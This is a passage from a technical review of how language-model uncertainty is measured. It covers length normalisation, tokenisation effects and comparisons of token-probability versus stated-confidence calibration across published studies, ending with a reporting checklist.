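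The 0.44 is also no longer a probability over texts. It may be useful for ranking, but a geometric mean of 0.44 doesn't express 44% confidence in anything. Imagine a model with a vocabulary of two tokens, each with probability 0.5 at every position. There are 1,024 possible texts of ten tokens, and their probabilities add up to 1. Their geometric means are all 0.5 and add up to 512. Bakman, Tao and colleagues (2024) acknowledge in *MARS* that the length-normalised score does not correspond to an actual probability distribution. They point out that dividing every score by the sum of all the scores would produce one without changing the ranking. However, nobody can compute that sum for real text, and the resulting numbers would again be tiny.

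Vashurin and colleagues measured how much length dependence remains in practice. They had models of 8 to 9 billion parameters translate sentences into English, summarise BBC articles in one sentence and solve school mathematics problems. For 2,000 random items from each dataset, they fitted one straight line of uncertainty score against output length and another of output quality against output length. These are the slopes for Llama 3.1 8B. Length was rescaled, so only the signs and rough sizes matter.

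| Task | Uncertainty: −log P | Uncertainty: −(log P) / n | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| German–English translation (2014 test set) | 0.445 | −0.076 | −0.027 |
| Summaries | 0.142 | −0.261 | 0.062 |
| Mathematics | 0.418 | −0.109 | −0.277 |

A positive slope in the first two columns means that longer outputs look more uncertain. In translation, averaging usually removed most of the length dependence, but it also reversed the sign of the slope in all 24 combinations of model and translation test. In summarisation, the averaged score depended on length more strongly than the plain score did, in the opposite direction. Some of that may be justified, since longer summaries were slightly better. The result is harder to justify in mathematics, where longer solutions were wrong more often but their averaged scores indicated more certainty.

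### Subtracting the effect of length

The correction that Vashurin and colleagues propose is to subtract the uncertainty that would be normal for an output of that length. They fit a line to a set of outputs from the same model and task, and keep the difference:

corrected uncertainty = u − (α × n + β),

where u is the original score, and α and β are the slope and intercept of the line.

Suppose the line for −log P is 0.8 × n + 2. The sentence about Nicole has five tokens and a value of 4.53, which is 1.47 below its expected 6.0. Another statement has twelve tokens and a value of 10.6, which is 1.0 below its expected 11.6. The shorter statement is far less uncertain by plain log probability, but the longer one is slightly less uncertain by the average per token, at 0.88 against 0.91. After the correction, the shorter one is again less uncertain, but by a small margin.

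If quality really changes with length, removing the whole trend would throw away useful information. For summaries and mathematics, the researchers therefore fitted a second line, for quality against length, and added that trend back into the score. Unlike the first step, this one needs examples of known quality.

They judged the result by the prediction-rejection ratio, which measures how much average quality improves as the most uncertain outputs are discarded. A random order scores 0 and a perfect one scores 1. In translation, with quality measured by the automatic metric COMET, the correction raised the ratio by an average of 0.09 for plain log probability and 0.05 for the averaged version. On the mathematics problems, it raised the ratio by 0.09 for the averaged version and made no difference to the plain one, which had already pointed in the right direction. The gains for summaries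 were 0.03 and 0.01.

A researcher scoring a list of statements could fit such a line too, but the experiments covered only text that the models had generated. The line may also fit poorly for another subject or style, where a typical token is more or less predictable.

### Weighting tokens by meaning

Another approach is to give more weight to the tokens that answer the question. Bakman and colleagues use the question of which planet is known as the Red Planet, with the reply "Mars is known as the Red Planet". Only "Mars" is informative, since the rest repeats the question. Their score, Meaning-Aware Response Scoring or MARS, raises each token's probability to its own power:

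MARS = P(w₁)^a₁ × P(w₂)^a₂ × … × P(wₙ)^aₙ, with aᵢ = 1/(2n) + uᵢ/2.

Each P(wᵢ) is conditioned on the question and the earlier tokens, as usual. The uᵢ are importance values that add up to 1. The researchers obtained them by removing one phrase of the answer at a time and using a separate model to score how closely the shortened answer still matched the full one. They then trained a small model to estimate these values in a single pass.

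Suppose each word is one token, and "Mars" has a probability of 0.3 while the six other words have 0.95 each (these numbers are invented). The geometric mean is 0.81, which suggests the model is confident. If "Mars" has an importance of 0.94 and the other words 0.01 each, the MARS score is 0.51.

On three sets of general questions and five models, this method beat the geometric mean every time, by 2.8 AUROC points on average and 5.8 at most. On a set of 415 medical questions, whose answers often ran to several sentences, the gain was only about half a point. Predictable tokens hurt performance when they are given too much weight. If a model answers "Shakespeare" in two tokens, "Shake" and "speare", the second is almost certain given the first. A variant of the method that gave a phrase's whole weight to its most predictable token lowered AUROC for one model from 75.1 to 69.9, slightly worse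 than the geometric mean.

These comparisons leave out the plain product, so they show that MARS improves on averaging but not that either is better than no normalisation. Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025) tested a wider range of methods in *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods*. Adjusting token likelihoods by semantic importance seemed counterproductive in most settings, and length normalisation did harm in practically all of them. The exception was a test of whether scrambling the input raises uncertainty.

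That conclusion needs two qualifications. First, the weighting methods in their table of question-answering results are TokenSAR and SAR, which follow the same idea as MARS but are not the same method. Second, the question-answering results are more mixed than that. Plain log probability of the model's answer was among the best three methods in 37.5% of tests, the length of the answer alone in 31.2%, and perplexity in 12.5%. But semantic entropy, which measures how widely sampled answers spread over different meanings, was among the best three in 56.2% of tests with length normalisation and only 12.5% without it.

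Merely counting tokens did better than perplexity, probably because models tend to write more when they get a question wrong, as they did on the mathematics problems. The plain product of token probabilities therefore benefits from penalising length, and averaging removes that benefit. Penalising length would not help with statements that a researcher supplies, because there is no reason for false statements in a test set to be longer than true ones. If the false ones happen to be longer, the plain product will look better at detecting falsehood than it is.

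### One string, many token sequences

The same sentence can usually be split into tokens in many ways, although each sentence so far has had one fixed sequence. In *Should you marginalize over possible tokenizations?*, Chirkova, Kruszewski and colleagues (2023) give the example of a vocabulary that contains "a", "b", "c", "ab", "ca" and "cab". The string "cab" can then be a single token, "ca" + "b", "c" + "ab", or "c" + "a" + "b". If every possible fragment is in the vocabulary, a string of k characters has 2^(k−1) tokenisations, which would be about two million for the 22 characters of "She will get sunburned". Real vocabularies allow fewer, but the number still grows exponentially with length.

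A tokeniser always picks the same one of these, the default tokenisation, and standard scoring counts only that one. The full probability of a string S is the sum over every token sequence T that spells it:

P(S) = Σ P(T), over all T that spell S.

Adding up these terms is called marginalising over tokenisations. It resembles the sum over paraphrases in the previous section, except that every term represents the same characters. Standard scoring always underestimates the total because it leaves out terms that cannot be negative.

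The sum has too many terms to compute for a text of any length, so Chirkova and colleagues estimated it by importance sampling. They drew K tokenisations at random from a distribution Q that they could compute, and took the average

P(S) ≈ (1/K) × Σ P(Tₖ) / Q(Tₖ).

Dividing by Q corrects for the sampler drawing some tokenisations more often than others. Say a word has only two tokenisations, with probabilities 0.18 and 0.02, and the sampler draws the first 80% of the time. The first contributes 0.18/0.8 = 0.225 when drawn and the second 0.02/0.2 = 0.10. The long-run average is 0.8 × 0.225 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.20, which is the correct total. The estimate converges fastest when Q is close to the model's own distribution over tokenisations, so the researchers used the model to score the possible tokenisations of each word and drew one with probability proportional to its score. They drew 30 tokenisations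 for each text of about 800 tokens.

They tested GPT-2 and BLOOM, a multilingual model with 1.7 billion parameters. Marginalising reduced the bits per character by between 0.10% (French and Vietnamese) and 1.99% (transcribed speeches). For GPT-2, the reduction was 0.30% on English news and 0.45% on Wikipedia articles. It was 1.56% on tweets and 1.31% on Basque. For 90% of the words in Wikipedia, the sampler gave the default tokenisation a probability above 0.999. Most of the exceptions were rare words such as "temnospondyls".

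These percentages refer to logarithms, so they understate the change in the probability itself. For GPT-2 on Wikipedia, the average gap was 0.005 bits per character, or 0.2 bits over a 40-character statement, which makes the statement 15% more probable. The gap varies widely between strings. For some short strings in the same study, the researchers could list every tokenisation and compare the exact total probability with the standard one. The difference was about 0.01% for "It's Friday today", but the exact probability was about 1.4 times the standard one for "Did organgatuangs fly" and about 1.8 times for "runspiration from quotes".

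In *Decoding-Free Sampling Strategies for LLM Marginalization*, Pohl, Cognetta and colleagues (2025) again found most of the probability on the default tokenisation, this time in newer models, Llama 2 and Gemma 3. They also warn that importance sampling often gives a total that is much too low. Their sampler chose one token at a time, unlike the word-by-word method of Chirkova and colleagues, which came close to the exact sum on the short strings. Much of the remaining probability belonged to sequences that differ from the default in a single place, for instance because one token is split in two. This suggests a check for short statements that takes little compute, which is to add up the probabilities of the default and its nearest variants. Because this counts each tokenisation only once, the sum can't exceed the true total.

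### Spaces and the ends of words

Tokenisers for the GPT models and many others attach the space to the word that follows it. A token such as " mark", with a leading space, shows where a word begins but not where it ends. After "She saw the", the probability of " mark" therefore includes all the texts that continue with "er" and turn out to say "marker". Pimentel and Meister (2024), in *How to Compute the Probability of a Word*, found that many studies in linguistics had overlooked this. Their correction multiplies the usual score by a ratio:

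P(word | context) = P(tokens of the word | context) × B(after the word) / B(before the word),

where B is the probability that the next token starts a new word or that the text ends. If " mark" has probability 0.002, B is 0.90 after it and 0.99 before it, the corrected probability is 0.0018.

Nearly all of this correction cancels over a whole sentence. The B after one word is the B before the next, so multiplying the corrected word probabilities leaves only one correction, the B at the end of the sentence divided by the B at the start. That correction is small if the scored text includes the full stop. The effects were modest even for single words. Pimentel and Meister repeated earlier analyses of reading times and word lengths with corrected probabilities and got different numbers but reached the same conclusions.

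When one candidate answer is the beginning of another, its score can include the probability of the longer answer. For example, if a tokeniser splits "Nigeria" into "Niger" and "ia", the score of "Niger" includes all the probability of "Nigeria". Scoring a full stop or an end-of-text token after each answer prevents this.

A misplaced space can distort the probability far more. In *From Language Models over Tokens to Language Models over Characters*, Vieira, LeBrun and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-2 the prompt "In the kingdom of the blind, the". The token " one", which includes the leading space, had a probability of 0.98 of coming next. When they moved the space to the end of the prompt, the probability of "one" fell to 0.0000005. In the training text, the space before "one" is nearly always part of the same token, so a separate space followed by "one" hardly ever occurs. In Nicole's example,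 the prompt should therefore end directly after "Consequence:", and the first scored token should be " She" with its space.

### Words that are single tokens

Marginalising deals with how a trained model divides its probability among the different ways to split a string into tokens. The choice of vocabulary also affects what the model learns during training. Lesci, Meister and colleagues (2025) prove in *Causal Estimation of Tokenisation Bias* that a perfect model would give a word the same probability whether its vocabulary contains the word as a single token or only in pieces. They call the difference in real models tokenisation bias.

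The effect of tokenisation on a word's probability is difficult to measure because words that are single tokens are also more frequent. Comparing "hello" with "appoggiatura" would mostly show that people write "hello" more often. Lesci and colleagues solved this with a regression discontinuity design, which compares cases just above and just below an arbitrary threshold. Common tokenisation algorithms build their vocabulary by adding one item at a time, in order of usefulness, until they reach a fixed size such as 32,000. The 31,999th item is much like the 32,001st, except that it is in the vocabulary. Any sudden drop in probability at the threshold must therefore come from the tokenisation.

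In a model with 57 million parameters, strings just inside the vocabulary had an average log probability of −7.72, while those just outside would have had −10.60. Being a single token made a string roughly 17 times as probable. The factor was about 2.7 in a model with 850 million parameters and similar in one with 340 million, and further training did not shrink the effect. The researchers trained all these models themselves on English text, and the largest is small by current standards, so the size of the effect in a leading model is unknown. The estimate is also for strings near the vocabulary threshold, which are fairly rare.

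Marginalising would probably not remove tokenisation bias, which lowers the probability of the default token sequence. Marginalising only adds back the probability of the less usual sequences, which is small for most words. Lesci and colleagues suggest that tokenisation bias may also explain part of length bias, since a text that needs more tokens loses more probability than its content warrants.

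### Comparing short English statements

Apart from stray spaces, which are avoidable, the number of tokens has the largest effect on the probability of a short statement in ordinary English. At an average probability of 0.40 per token, as in Nicole's sentence, five extra tokens make a statement about 100 times less probable. Marginalising usually has a far smaller effect, and is needed only if the statement contains rare names, technical terms or misspellings. The word-boundary correction is unnecessary if every statement ends with a full stop.

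Tokenisation bias is harder to dismiss because it can remain even in carefully matched sentences, such as the earlier pair naming Canberra and Sydney as the capital of Australia. If "Sydney" is one token and "Canberra" is two, the false statement has an advantage unrelated to geography. A factor of 2.7 would be enough to reverse a close comparison. Averaging over tokens would not reliably correct this, because the second half of "Canberra" is highly predictable and would raise the average. Researchers can avoid most of the problem by using the likelihood ratios from the previous section, because both scores in each ratio involve the same tokens.

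## Which score is better calibrated on questions with known answers

Researchers who have compared stated probabilities with token scores on thousands of questions with known answers disagree about which is better calibrated. Some of the disagreement reflects real differences between models, but much of it arises because studies measured different quantities under similar names or used prompts with seemingly unimportant differences.

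### Base models and lettered options

The evidence that token probabilities can be well calibrated comes mostly from base models. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath et al., 2022) tested models with 0.8 to 52 billion parameters that Anthropic had trained only to predict text. Each prompt listed lettered answers, and each answer's score was the probability of its letter. For the largest model, these probabilities were close to how often the answers were right on MMLU and on BIG-Bench, a large collection of varied tests. Calibration improved with model size and with a few solved examples in the prompt. It was good even on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions.

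Kadavath and colleagues considered it crucial to list the answer options in the prompt, because without them competing wordings such as "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president" would harm calibration. Their result therefore supports using first-token probabilities when the options are listed, but it does not extend to the probability of a sentence.

Choosing among listed options is also easier than judging one answer alone. Replacing the last option with "none of the above" lowered both accuracy and calibration, and even the largest model chose that option too rarely. P(True) was also poorly calibrated when a model judged its own answers without any solved examples in the prompt, and the score usually stayed near 50%. Adding examples improved calibration more than ranking. On short-answer tasks, it also helped to show the model five of its own answers to a question before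 asking whether a particular one was true.

### What preference training does to token probabilities

In a brief experiment, Kadavath and colleagues tested chat models that Anthropic had trained from these base models with human feedback. The chat models' token probabilities looked badly calibrated, which did not surprise the researchers, because such training rewards the replies people prefer. Changing the temperature to 2.5 largely fixed this on three different tests. A temperature T raises every probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. If a model gives four options probabilities of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01, a temperature of 2.5 changes these to about 0.675, 0.108, 0.108 and 0.108, which lowers the model's confidence in its top choice without changing that choice.

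*Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (Xiao, Hou and colleagues, 2025) traces the overconfidence to an effect called preference collapse. Preference training uses pairs of replies, one of which people liked better. If 70% of people prefer reply A to reply B, a model that reflected their preferences would split its probability between them 70 to 30, but training tends to move nearly all of it to A. Xiao and colleagues argue that this carries over to multiple-choice questions, where the model puts nearly all its probability on one letter, whether or not that answer is right.

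Xiao and colleagues deliberately picked four badly calibrated chat models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, whose ECE on multiple-choice questions ranged from 0.14 to 0.20. Further training on 3,000 questions with the correct answer letters reduced this to between 0.02 and 0.07, while fitting a temperature reduced it to between 0.06 and 0.11. On a science test that the training had not covered, the fitted temperature did about as well as the extra training for one model and better for another. They left out Meta's own release of Llama 3.1 8B partly because its calibration was decent, so their figures show what preference training can do to calibration and are not typical values.

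*Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares versions of Llama 3.1 8B from successive stages of training. On medical exam questions, ECE was 14.9% after training to imitate example replies and 25.1% after further training on preferences. It barely changed, to 25.2%, after reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. The base version of the closely related Llama 3 8B had an ECE of 9.5% on the same test. Preference training therefore caused the largest increase, but training on example replies had probably already raised ECE somewhat.

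Luo and colleagues recalibrated the chat model by using the base model in place of an answer key. They ran both models on the same unlabelled questions and fitted a temperature that brought the chat model's probabilities close to the base model's. Fitting on all the questions made the chat model underconfident, because when the two models choose different answers, the base model's confidence in its own answer often understates how likely the chat model's answer is to be right. They therefore fitted the temperature only on questions where both models chose the same answer. This reduced the average ECE of Gemma 3 12B across the subjects of MMLU from 23.7% to 8.6%. The method also worked for GPT-4o with Gemma's base model as the reference, reducing ECE on the medical questions from 21.2% to 7.0%.

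*Calibrating Language Models with Adaptive Temperature Scaling* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier correction that predicts a separate temperature for each token, because training on human feedback distorts some predictions more than others. The success of all these methods suggests that preference training preserves much of the information about correctness and mainly distorts the scale of the scores.

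### Stated probabilities against sampled answers

Tian and colleagues asked whether a stated probability could avoid this problem. They tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Claude 1, Claude 2 and Llama 2 70B Chat on 1,000 general-knowledge questions from TriviaQA, 1,000 science exam questions from SciQ and all 817 questions from TruthfulQA. The models saw no answer options, and GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 judged whether each reply matched the reference answer.

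The simplest prompt asked the model for only its best guess and the probability that it was correct. Other prompts asked for two or four guesses with a probability for each, for the probability in a second message, or for a phrase such as "Likely" instead of a number. The main alternative was the answer's frequency across ten samples, which the paper calls the "label probability". The table lists the stated value first and the sampled frequency second. AUC is again the area under the curve of accuracy against coverage, and higher is better.

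| Model | TriviaQA ECE | SciQ ECE | TruthfulQA ECE | TriviaQA AUC | SciQ AUC | TruthfulQA AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.068 / 0.140 | 0.234 / 0.256 | 0.389 / 0.451 | 0.879 / 0.869 | 0.744 / 0.752 | 0.545 / 0.418 |
| GPT-4 | 0.024 / 0.078 | 0.201 / 0.219 | 0.350 / 0.445 | 0.937 / 0.950 | 0.843 / 0.820 | 0.622 / 0.462 |
| Claude 1 | 0.049 / 0.074 | 0.265 / 0.216 | 0.440 / 0.432 | 0.839 / 0.915 | 0.663 / 0.786 | 0.411 / 0.418 |
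| Claude 2 | 0.072 / 0.089 | 0.204 / 0.181 | 0.345 / 0.409 | 0.903 / 0.882 | 0.776 / 0.762 | 0.573 / 0.319 |
| Llama 2 70B Chat | 0.071 / 0.151 | 0.196 / 0.266 | 0.386 / 0.405 | 0.793 / 0.865 | 0.648 / 0.707 | 0.502 / 0.407 |

The stated probability had the lower ECE in 12 of the 15 comparisons but the higher AUC in only 8. Asking for a number reduced ECE by more than 50% for three models on TriviaQA, but never by as much as 30% on the other two datasets. For GPT-4 on TriviaQA, it reduced ECE by more than two thirds but slightly lowered AUC. For Claude 1 on SciQ, the sampled frequency was clearly better by both measures.

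Asking for several guesses improved calibration much more. With four guesses instead of one, GPT-4's ECE on SciQ fell from 0.201 to 0.056, while its AUC fell from 0.843 to 0.815. For GPT-3.5 on TruthfulQA, ECE fell from 0.389 to 0.203 and AUC from 0.545 to 0.455. The stated probabilities moved closer to the models' accuracy but did not separate right answers from wrong ones any better.

Tian and colleagues also fitted a temperature to both kinds of score. For GPT-4 on SciQ, this reduced the ECE to 0.084 for the stated probability but only to 0.165 for the sampled frequency. One likely reason is that a frequency of 1, which occurs whenever all ten samples agree, stays at 1 at any temperature.

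This study measured GPT-3.5's sampled frequencies, which the caption of its first figure calls "log probabilities". It did not test sentence probability or the token likelihood of a short answer. *A Survey on Uncertainty Quantification of Large Language Models* (2024) makes the broader claim that stated confidence is better calibrated than "raw, conditional token probabilities", which this study's experiments cannot support. In the same passage, the survey adds that other studies generally favour token-based methods.

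The two methods could also produce different answers to the same question. The stated probability was for the guess in a single reply, while the sampled frequency was for the most common answer in ten replies to a different prompt. A difference in AUC may therefore partly reflect which prompt produced more correct answers.

### Later comparisons

Ni, Bi and colleagues (2024), in *Are Large Language Models More Honest in Their Probabilistic or Verbalized Confidence?*, reached the opposite conclusion using actual token probabilities. They tested four chat models on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions that people had typed into Google. For stated confidence, they told each model to add "certain" or "uncertain" after its answer rather than give a number. For token likelihood, they averaged the log probabilities of the answer's tokens and used a cut-off to convert the result into "certain"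 or "uncertain". They chose the cut-off that worked best on a fifth of the questions and tested it on the rest.

Their measure, alignment, is the share of questions on which the model is either certain and right or uncertain and wrong. The last column of the table adds the alignment a model would get by calling every answer uncertain, which equals its error rate.

| Model | Accuracy | Stated alignment | Token alignment | Always "uncertain" |
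|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 30% | 45% | 73% | 70% |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 30% | 63% | 72% | 70% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct | 40% | 52% | 66% | 60% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 42% | 53% | 67% | 58% |

The token score did much better than the stated judgments, but mostly because of its fitted cut-off. The models were wrong more often than right, and the cut-off marked between 64% and 90% of their answers as uncertain. Always replying "uncertain" would have done only 2 to 10 percentage points worse than the token score. The stated judgments had no fitted cut-off and did worse than that constant reply for every model. Ni and colleagues also measured how each score correlated with correctness without a cut-off, and the token score's correlation was still generally stronger. This is better evidence that the token score ranked the answers more accurately.

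*Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (2023) found that agreement among sampled answers did better than stated confidence, using a prompt that asked for reasoning, an answer and a confidence together. For this reason, Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, list it among the studies that disagree with Tian and colleagues, who found that sampled agreement had a higher ECE than a stated number in most comparisons. *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (2025) uses three scores: a token score based on the average log probability of the whole generated response, a stated number from a prompt that asks for reasoning, and another language model's rating of the hedging words in the reply.

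Luo and colleagues used the prompts of Tian and colleagues as a baseline on multiple-choice questions from MMLU and found that stated numbers did significantly worse than methods based on option letters. That holds for the recalibrated letter probabilities, but before recalibration the two were close for three of the four models in their main table. For Qwen3 8B, the ECE was 16.8% for the stated number and 16.4% for the letters. For Llama 3 70B, it was 11.2% for the stated number and 12.9% for the letters. Only Yi 1.5 34B had a large difference, with 27.2% for the stated number and 16.2% for the letters.

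The choice of formula for token confidence can matter as much as the choice between stated and token confidence. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) compares three formulas on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions. For a distilled 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, ECE was 0.58 for the sum of the answer's log probabilities, 0.38 for their average, and 0.32 to 0.34 for a score comparing the model's probabilities for "True" and "False".

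*From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* (Ma, Schell and colleagues, 2026) compares only token scores, on mathematics problems, so its results cannot settle whether stated numbers are better calibrated. With Qwen3 8B in thinking mode, where the model reasons before it answers, the average probability of the final answer's tokens had an ECE of 0.042 on the school problems of GSM8K and 0.190 on a harder version. These values match the model's error rates of 4.2% and 19.0% because the score was close to 1 for practically every answer. It was that high because the reasoning had already determined the final number.

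Averaging the token probabilities over the whole solution lowered ECE for all 15 combinations of model and dataset. With Llama 3.1 8B on GSM8K, ECE fell from 0.166 to 0.053. On the harder version, where the model solved only 35% of the problems, it fell from 0.622 to 0.457, which is still very poor. Ma and colleagues then fitted isotonic regression, which replaces each score with an estimated accuracy without reversing the order of the scores. This reduced the ECE of the final-answer score on the harder problems from 0.622 to 0.064, and as few as 50 labelled examples brought substantial improvement. But a correction fitted on the hard problems increased Llama's ECE on the easy ones by 0.189.

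If a score is nearly constant, such a correction can also lower its ECE just by replacing it with the model's average accuracy.

### The same answers scored in three contexts

The studies so far differ in their models, questions, answers, prompts and measures. Kim and Kang kept the answers fixed to find out how much the measurement itself matters. They tested five chat models, each with 7 to 9 billion parameters, on four datasets: TriviaQA, SciQ, TruthfulQA and four subjects from MMLU. The 20 combinations of model and dataset, or settings, had 734 to 1,155 questions each. The models answered in free text, even when the questions came with answer options.

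Each model answered every question using the single-guess prompt of Tian and colleagues, which produced an answer and a stated probability in one reply. Kim and Kang graded the answer, then placed it after three different texts, which they call contexts, and each time computed the geometric mean of its token probabilities. The answer, stated probability and grade stayed the same across contexts, so only this token score changed.

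| Context | Text before the answer | Mean token score | Token ECE | Token AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare | the question and "Answer:" in the user's message | 0.149 | 0.309 | 0.568 |
| "Answer:" slot | the question in the user's message, "Answer:" at the start of the reply | 0.185 | 0.297 | 0.549 |
| "Guess:" slot | the original prompt, "Guess:" at the start of the reply | 0.732 | 0.308 | 0.757 |

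The stated probability had an ECE of 0.433 and an AUROC of 0.702. It ranked right and wrong answers much better than the token score did when the tokens were scored in the bare context. When the same answers were scored in the "Guess:" slot, where the model had produced them, the token score ranked them better.

The token score had a higher AUROC in the "Guess:" slot than in the bare context in all 20 settings. The context therefore changes how the token score ranks the answers as well as the scale of the scores.

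The token score's average ECE changes little in the table because large changes in opposite directions cancel out. In the bare context, the average absolute gap in ECE between the stated probability and the token score was 0.304. Moving to the "Guess:" slot changed the gap by an average of 0.287 in absolute value. The change was statistically distinguishable from zero in 19 settings for ECE and 17 for AUROC.

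Whether the new context improved calibration depended mainly on the model's accuracy. An average token score of 0.149 is too low for most models, and an average of 0.732 is too high. For a model that answers 75% of the questions correctly, 0.732 is almost exactly right on average and 0.149 is far off, but for one that answers 25% correctly, 0.149 is much closer. The token score was better calibrated in the "Guess:" slot in eight of the ten settings with accuracy above 50%, and in none of the settings with accuracy below 50%. Two studies can therefore report different ECEs simply because one used harder questions.

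Switching from the bare context to the "Guess:" slot changed which score was better in 8 of the 20 settings under ECE and in 13 under AUROC. In 5 of those 13, the difference between the scores in at least one context was small enough to be noise. Kim and Kang treat such flips as secondary because a small change can reverse a close comparison.

### The instruction matters most

The bare context and the "Guess:" slot differ in several ways, so Kim and Kang added the parts of the longer prompt one at a time. They scored the original answers after each version of the prompt, starting the reply once with "Answer:" and once with "Guess:".

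| Prompt | AUROC after "Answer:" | AUROC after "Guess:" | Mean token score after "Guess:" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question alone | 0.549 | 0.611 | 0.229 |
| With a request for only a short guess | 0.722 | 0.719 | 0.582 |
| With the original layout but no request for a probability | 0.742 | 0.759 | 0.663 |
| Full original prompt | 0.709 | 0.757 | 0.732 |

Most of the improvement came from telling the model to write only a short guess. Also asking for a probability raised the scores after "Guess:" but barely changed their ranking. A plausible explanation is that a chat model normally answers a plain question in a sentence. After "What is the capital of Australia?", it may give a high probability to "The" and a low one to "Canberra" as the first word, even if it is sure of the answer. The score for "Canberra" would then mostly measure whether the model would answer in one word, which is another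 case of the problem of competing wordings. Telling the model to keep the answer short removes much of that uncertainty, so the remaining differences in probability depend more on the answer itself.

Tests on the base versions of the five models fit this explanation. Their token scores from the "Guess:" slot ranked answers better in only 9 of 20 settings, perhaps because base models respond less to instructions. But these models often ignored the required format, and fewer than 40% of the questions remained usable for three of the five.

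Moving from the prompt that asked only for a short guess to the "Guess:" slot changed the ECE gap by 0.113 and the AUROC gap by 0.050. These changes are much smaller than those from the bare context, and no setting had a clear flip. But it isn't enough for a paper to report that its token scores came from a prompt without a confidence request. A plain question and an instruction to give a short guess both fit that description, and which score was better differed clearly between them in four settings under ECE and three under AUROC.

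The score also depends on where the answer came from. When scored in the "Guess:" slot, answers the model had generated there averaged 0.187 higher than its answers to the same questions from the short-guess prompt. When both sets were scored in the bare context, where neither had been generated, the difference was 0.008. A cut-off chosen for a model's own answers may therefore reject too many answers from elsewhere.

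Kim and Kang conclude that no context is neutral and that the choice of context should depend on the intended use. A system that scores its own answer before showing it to a user should read the token probabilities, and fit any correction to them, under the prompt that produced the answer. A correction fitted in one context and applied in the other raised the Brier score in every setting, by an average of 0.124 to 0.149 for isotonic regression.

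### Grading and the choice of answer

The rule for marking answers as correct can change the comparison too. Kim and Kang normally marked an answer correct if it contained an accepted answer or was contained in one. On 15 settings without TruthfulQA, they also tried requiring an exact match after removing capitals and punctuation, which lowered average accuracy from 49% to 39%. In the bare context, this changed the ECE gap by 0.181, always in favour of the token score. The token score was usually too low there, so the drop in accuracy reduced its calibration error, while the stated probability was already too high, so its error grew. In the "Guess:" slot, both scores were too high, and the gap changed by only 0.005. The rule affected AUROC much less.

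Using the probability of the first token instead of the geometric mean changed the ECE gap by about 0.05 to 0.06. Replacing the standard ECE calculation with alternatives that do not use fixed groups changed the gap by at most 0.027 on average.

Scoring the reference answer instead of the model's own answer in the "Guess:" slot reduced the mean token score from 0.732 to 0.273 and raised AUROC from 0.757 to 0.783. AUROC rose mostly because the reference answer tends to be probable when the model has just given that answer and improbable when it has given a different one, not because the score measures confidence better. A system in use could not compute this score because it has no answer key.

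With lettered options in the prompt, the context had much less effect. The ECE gap changed by less than 0.06 for four of the five models, but for Qwen3.5 9B it changed by 0.343 on SciQ and 0.148 on MMLU. The context never changed which score had the better AUROC. The prompts always asked for a single letter, which left little uncertainty about the form of the answer. Kadavath and colleagues had found good calibration with this format.

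### Stated probabilities for supplied answers

Stated probabilities avoid competition between wordings, but they can still depend on an answer's wording. To test this, Kim and Kang inserted an answer of their choice after "Guess:" and let the model write only the probability. The insertion itself had little effect, since reinserting the model's own answer changed its average stated probability by at most 0.022 in any setting.

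TriviaQA lists several accepted forms of each answer. The models stated a probability 0.114 higher for the main form than for the first alternative, although both are correct. The difference disappeared when the two forms were identical. The main form was also the one the models produced more often, matching 77% of their own correct answers, compared with 18% for the alternative.

On average, the models gave correct answers a probability only 0.056 higher than plausible wrong answers, which came from other models that had failed the same question. The correct answer received the same probability as the wrong one in 46% of the pairs and a lower one in 22%. On TriviaQA, the average difference was 0.074, smaller than the 0.114 difference between two forms of a correct answer. When the researchers used the less familiar form of the correct answer, the wrong answer received a slightly higher probability.

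This test was hard because it used questions that at least one other model had got wrong, and the tested models answered only 24% of them correctly. The models could recognise answers that made no sense, giving those taken from unrelated questions an average score of 0.18, compared with 0.76 for the plausible wrong answers.

When a model had answered a question incorrectly, it assigned about the same probability to its own wrong answer as to the correct one, and 0.044 more to its own wrong answer than to another model's. The prompt did not identify who had written the answer. The model may assign a high probability to its own answer for the same reasons that it gave that answer.

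### What a comparison should report

Kim and Kang turn their findings into a checklist for anyone comparing stated and token confidence:

- Give the prompt and sampling settings that produced the answer.
- Use the model's own answer for both the token score and the grade.
- Give the full text that precedes the answer when computing the token score, including the chat formatting and the place where the answer starts.
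- Explain how the token probabilities are combined.
- Describe the grading rule and the answer format.
- Report a ranking measure such as AUROC beside ECE, and specify how ECE is calculated.
- Give confidence intervals for the gap, and name a winner only where the result is clear.
- If the model rates an answer that it did not write, give the source and exact wording of that answer.

Kim and Kang also reviewed twelve published comparisons, which used fifteen methods in total. The papers explicitly stated the context of the token or sampling score for eleven of these methods. The prompt asked for confidence in five of the eleven and did not in six. The review was not systematic, but it shows that researchers have no common convention on whether the prompt should ask for confidence, the choice that had the largest effect in Kim and Kang's experiments.

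### Larger models

The effect of context did not shrink in the larger models that Kim and Kang tested. Moving from the bare context to the "Guess:" slot changed the ECE gap by an average of 0.354 for Qwen2.5 14B, 0.359 for Qwen2.5 32B and 0.337 for Qwen2.5 72B. The AUROC of the token score rose on all four datasets for these models and Ministral 3 14B. The 72B model answered only 250 questions on three of the datasets, so its figures are less precise.

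Given these results, the token scores of still larger chat models probably also depend on the instruction, since any such model gives a one-word answer a different probability after a plain question than after a request for brevity. The results don't show which score would be better calibrated for those models. The five smaller models' stated probabilities had an average ECE of 0.433, whereas GPT-4's had an ECE of 0.024 on TriviaQA in the study by Tian and colleagues. The questions and grading differed, but the gap is large enough to suggest that some larger models state far better calibrated probabilities.

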